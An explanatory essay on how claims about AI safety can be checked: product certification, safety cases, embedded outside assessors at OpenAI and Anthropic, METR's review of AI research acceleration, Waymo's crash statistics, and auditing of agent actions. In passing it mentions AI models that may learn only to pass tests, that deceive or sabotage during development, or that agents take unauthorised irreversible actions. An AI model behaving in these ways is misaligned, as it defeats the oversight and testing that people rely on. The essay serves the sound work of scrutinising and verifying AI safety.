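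Certification can also cover the product. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a scheme that researchers developed with the Swiss certification company CertX. They drew on 38 standards, guidelines and legal texts to write 139 objectives, with 260 ways to demonstrate that a system meets them. Some of these involve documents or procedures, and others involve technical tests. The researchers identified 95 technical methods and selected 50 for practical trials. Their software reruns the tests whenever a developer changes the model or the data, so the results don't go out of date as easily as those of a yearly audit.

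The researchers tried the workflow and methods on two image-recognition systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. They conclude that the trial shows the scheme is effective, but they give no pass or fail result for either system. The trial is evidence that assessors can apply the scheme to real products. To find out whether it separates safe systems from unsafe ones, the researchers would have to apply it to systems with known faults and count how many it detects.

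The scheme also has gaps where the public's concerns are strongest. It has 62 objectives for human oversight but no established technical methods for assessing that oversight, and it has only two objectives for safety. Fairness and privacy are still to be added, and Forster and colleagues note that no measure of fairness is universally accepted. They expect language models to be hard to include because the models' output depends so much on context. Even for image recognition, one objective requires the applicant to choose the performance measures, define the expected performance and justify the choice. An applicant could meet this objective with a low target, unless the certifier rejects the justification.

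### Safety cases

A product test provides more direct evidence than a process audit. The crisis chatbot's test, with at most one failure in 473 conversations, supports a claim about one version of the chatbot and one kind of conversation. Someone still has to explain why that result, together with everything else the developer knows, makes the product safe enough to release. A safety case does this with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

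Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms used safety cases long before AI companies did. For driverless vehicles, the main standard is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. The developer must argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe, address a long list of hazards, and have the argument independently assessed, but the standard doesn't require a particular technology or set a maximum crash rate. The developer must also track measurements that would reveal a false assumption after release. For example, if a robotaxi company claims in its safety case that its cars recognise closed freeways, each car that drives into a closure is evidence against that claim, even if nobody gets hurt.

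Part of a safety case for the crisis chatbot could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of replies to a stated intention to die break the rule | 473 test conversations in each of eight groups | A second failure in any group |
| The test conversations resemble real ones | Clinicians compare them with a sample of real conversations | Users often express intent in ways the tests leave out |
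| The judges notice failures | They review replies with known faults | They miss more than a set share |
| Staff will notice if the system gets worse | Drills with deliberately faulty versions | A drill in which no alarm goes off |

Writing the claims separately shows how much the conclusion depends on each one. Suppose a regulator is 95% confident in each of the four claims, and the conclusion needs all of them. If the doubts are independent, her confidence in the conclusion should be 0.95^4, or about 81%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. A developer who reports only the 95% from the statistical test overstates what the whole argument supports.

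A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the document contained serious errors and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. People who set out to prove that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. One remedy is to pay a separate team to argue that it is unsafe.

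For the most capable AI models, the evidence is weak. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could verify or falsify. Companies report scores on tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra supports outside auditing but worries that discussion of it has moved faster than the science. Her concern is the loss of human control over AI, a risk that researchers have no settled way to measure. This concern applies less to the shop's chatbot, because anyone can compare its answers with a manual.

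### Independent assessors

Outside assessors can look for evidence that a company's own staff would rather not find, if the company gives them enough access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and a tester who sees only the model can't examine those.

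Companies have also controlled what outsiders could publish. OpenAI reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offered to pay every assessor regardless of their results, and some declined payment.

OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to do this for a team from METR. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table compares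 the terms.

| Assessor | Access | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | METR publishes its results without an Anthropic veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; information from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or separate proof |
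| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information | One report, without results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and records from the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Independent, though OpenAI can request a delay |
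| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's terms for METR go further, although its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will not see the findings about the internal models.

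Assessors' access to staff is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees can tell an assessor what she has overlooked, which she is less likely to learn from documents because she mostly uses them to answer questions she already knows to ask. OpenAI replied that assessors can request conversations with people it has not approved in advance, that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

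Money can also compromise an assessor. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that AI companies have often paid the organisations that test their models and have hired away their staff. METR relies on donations and took no payment for its work at Anthropic, and Transluce takes none for its pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role is closer to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Even an unpaid assessor needs the AI company's permission to return for further work, which could make it reluctant to offend the company.

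### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

An assessor's independence is easiest to judge when the assessor finds something the company would prefer not to hear. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for how much AI speeds up research.

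METR had read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that version put the central estimate just below two but added that the company had plausibly exceeded it. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, as Anthropic had claimed, but that they had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

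METR therefore passed this test, because it publicly disagreed with a company while working in its offices. The test was moderate, since both sides agreed that the risk was low. A harder one would be a finding that a profitable product should come off the market. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models, so it did not concede METR's point.

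The public can check only part of METR's reasoning and has to trust METR for the rest. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much is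 missing.

Letting a company veto a review would be worse than letting it redact parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms that let Anthropic stop publication altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if ten assessors reviewed a company under such terms and the company blocked the three critical reviews, the public would see seven favourable ones and have no way of knowing about the others. A right to publish protects readers from this, even when no reviewer needs to use it.

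These assessors mostly study dangers from the most capable models, such as deception or sabotage during development. They do not test whether the appliance shop's chatbot gives correct advice about heaters. A hospital or bank that hires a tester for an ordinary application could still ask for the same terms: access to the records behind the company's claims, no company veto, and the right to disclose what the company removed.

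### What Waymo's crash record shows

Robotaxis have the best field evidence of any widely used AI application. Waymo's analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and finds that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. The calculation is:

reduction = 1 − (*C* ÷ *M*) ÷ *b*

Here *C* is the number of injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, *M* is the distance they drove in millions of miles, and *b* is the number of injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. Waymo can count *C* and *M* precisely, but the benchmark *b* is an estimate. In its published method, Waymo derives *b* from police crash records and traffic data for the areas where it operates, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most.

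Chance explains little of the 82% reduction. Suppose the human benchmark is four injury crashes per million miles. That is about 1,080 crashes over 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction leaves about 194. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 194 is about 167 to 221, or a reduction of 79.5% to 84.5%. This interval does not account for errors in the benchmark, which could be much larger.

Reporting is one source of such errors. American rules require Waymo to report its crashes to the federal government, but human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. Waymo's method corrects for this by raising the human crash rate, using a government estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If no injury crashes actually went unreported, the human rate would be only 68% as high, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to about 74% (1 − 0.18 ÷ 0.68).

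The choice of roads is harder to correct for. Waymo decides where and when its cars operate. If it suspended service during a storm while human drivers kept crashing, the comparison would make its cars look safer than they are, even if each area were weighted correctly. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and many old cars. That makes it a fair benchmark for a city that wants fewer injuries, but too easy a one for claiming that the software drives better than a sober, alert person in a new car.

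Waymo has a stake in the result, but outsiders can check much of it because the federal government publishes the crash reports. The insurer Swiss Re also worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims, which don't depend on whether anyone called the police. The study covered 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

There is much less evidence on deaths. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would cause about three deaths over 270 million miles. A fleet as deadly as the average would have a 37% chance of causing two or fewer over that distance. It would take many more miles to show a clear difference.

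A good average can also hide a serious weakness, such as the failure to recognise closed freeways that led California to bar Waymo from freeways. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction zone, and the cars are 100 times as likely to injure someone on such a mile as an average driver is on an ordinary one. Over 270 million miles, that would add about 11 injury crashes to the 194, and the reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%, even though road workers would face an intolerable risk. A regulator therefore needs separate results for dangerous situations, as well as reports of near misses in situations too rare for statistics.

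### Is there anything similar for chatbots and agents?

Waymo's comparison needs a count of injuries, a measure of use and a human benchmark. Chatbot companies know how many conversations take place but publish little about it, and nobody reliably counts the resulting injuries. These are harder to count than injuries from crashes because a person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never connect the result with the chatbot, whereas a crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report.

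It is also hard to decide what to compare an AI application with. A robotaxi can be compared with the human driver it replaces, but a chatbot may replace a doctor, a search engine, a friend or nothing at all. OpenAI's estimate that unwanted replies about self-harm fell by 65% compares two versions of its product, so it can't show whether users are better off than they would be without the chatbot.

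Experiments in real workplaces can compare work done with an AI application to work done without it. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an assistant, built on an OpenAI model, that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant than among those without it. The study found no significant difference between the groups in how many patients later reported feeling no better, and OpenAI helped run it. Still, it measured how mistakes in actual care differed with and without the assistant, which a benchmark score can't do.

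Agents would be easier to measure than chatbots in one respect, because software can log every action. A developer could publish how many actions its agents took, how many exceeded the user's permission, and how many of those were irreversible. To support a claim that fewer than 1 action in a million is both unauthorised and irreversible, the developer would need to review about 3 million randomly chosen actions and find none that were both. Automated review could cover that many, but the developer would also have to show how often the reviewing software misses a violation.

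Companies disclose much less than this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which academic researchers published in early 2026, examined 30 widely used agents. For 25 of them, the developer had disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Some of these companies may have run tests without publishing the results, but customers can't rely on unpublished results.

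Disclosure about the underlying models has also declined by one measure. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about how they build their models and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers added harder questions and new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. A comparison like Waymo's requires information about use and effects. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company with a dangerous product could still score highly, though outsiders would be more likely to notice the danger.

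### Is "trustworthy AI" an empty label?

Some critics consider the whole vocabulary of trustworthy AI a way to gain trust without earning it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was a member of the expert group that wrote the European guidelines. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, a newspaper article published when the guidelines appeared in 2019, he called trustworthy AI "a marketing narrative invented by industry". He had worked on a list of red lines, uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Under pressure from other members, many of them from industry, the group replaced the red lines with a milder section on "critical concerns". Metzinger argued that the resulting debate helped companies delay binding law.

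In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2023), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt make the related objection that the Act treats a system as trustworthy once experts judge its risks acceptable, although the people who bear those risks may have good reason to disagree. A patient does not start to trust a diagnostic tool just because an authority has accepted its error rate, and she may have had no say in that decision.

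The main reply is that specific, public commitments are more than a label. Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that developers should make claims precise enough for others to verify and support the audits and records that make this possible. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* defends SB 53, California's law on frontier models, on similar grounds.

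METR's work supports the reply. METR could find the miscounted survey answer and the misleading "not yet by a factor of 2" because Anthropic had made specific claims and let an outsider see what they were based on. The critics are still right about most uses of the phrase, since few companies publish a figure that anyone could prove wrong. Europe has since banned some kinds of social scoring, one of the uses on Metzinger's list. This suggests that the guidelines did not prevent binding law, though they may have delayed it.

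The appliance shop could print "trustworthy AI" beside its chat window with no risk of being proved wrong. Publishing its limit of 1 dangerous answer in 10,000 questions about electrical products would let a consumer group test the claim by asking the chatbot 30,000 such questions. Eight or more dangerous answers would be strong evidence that the claim was false, because a chatbot exactly at the limit would give that many only about 1% of the time.
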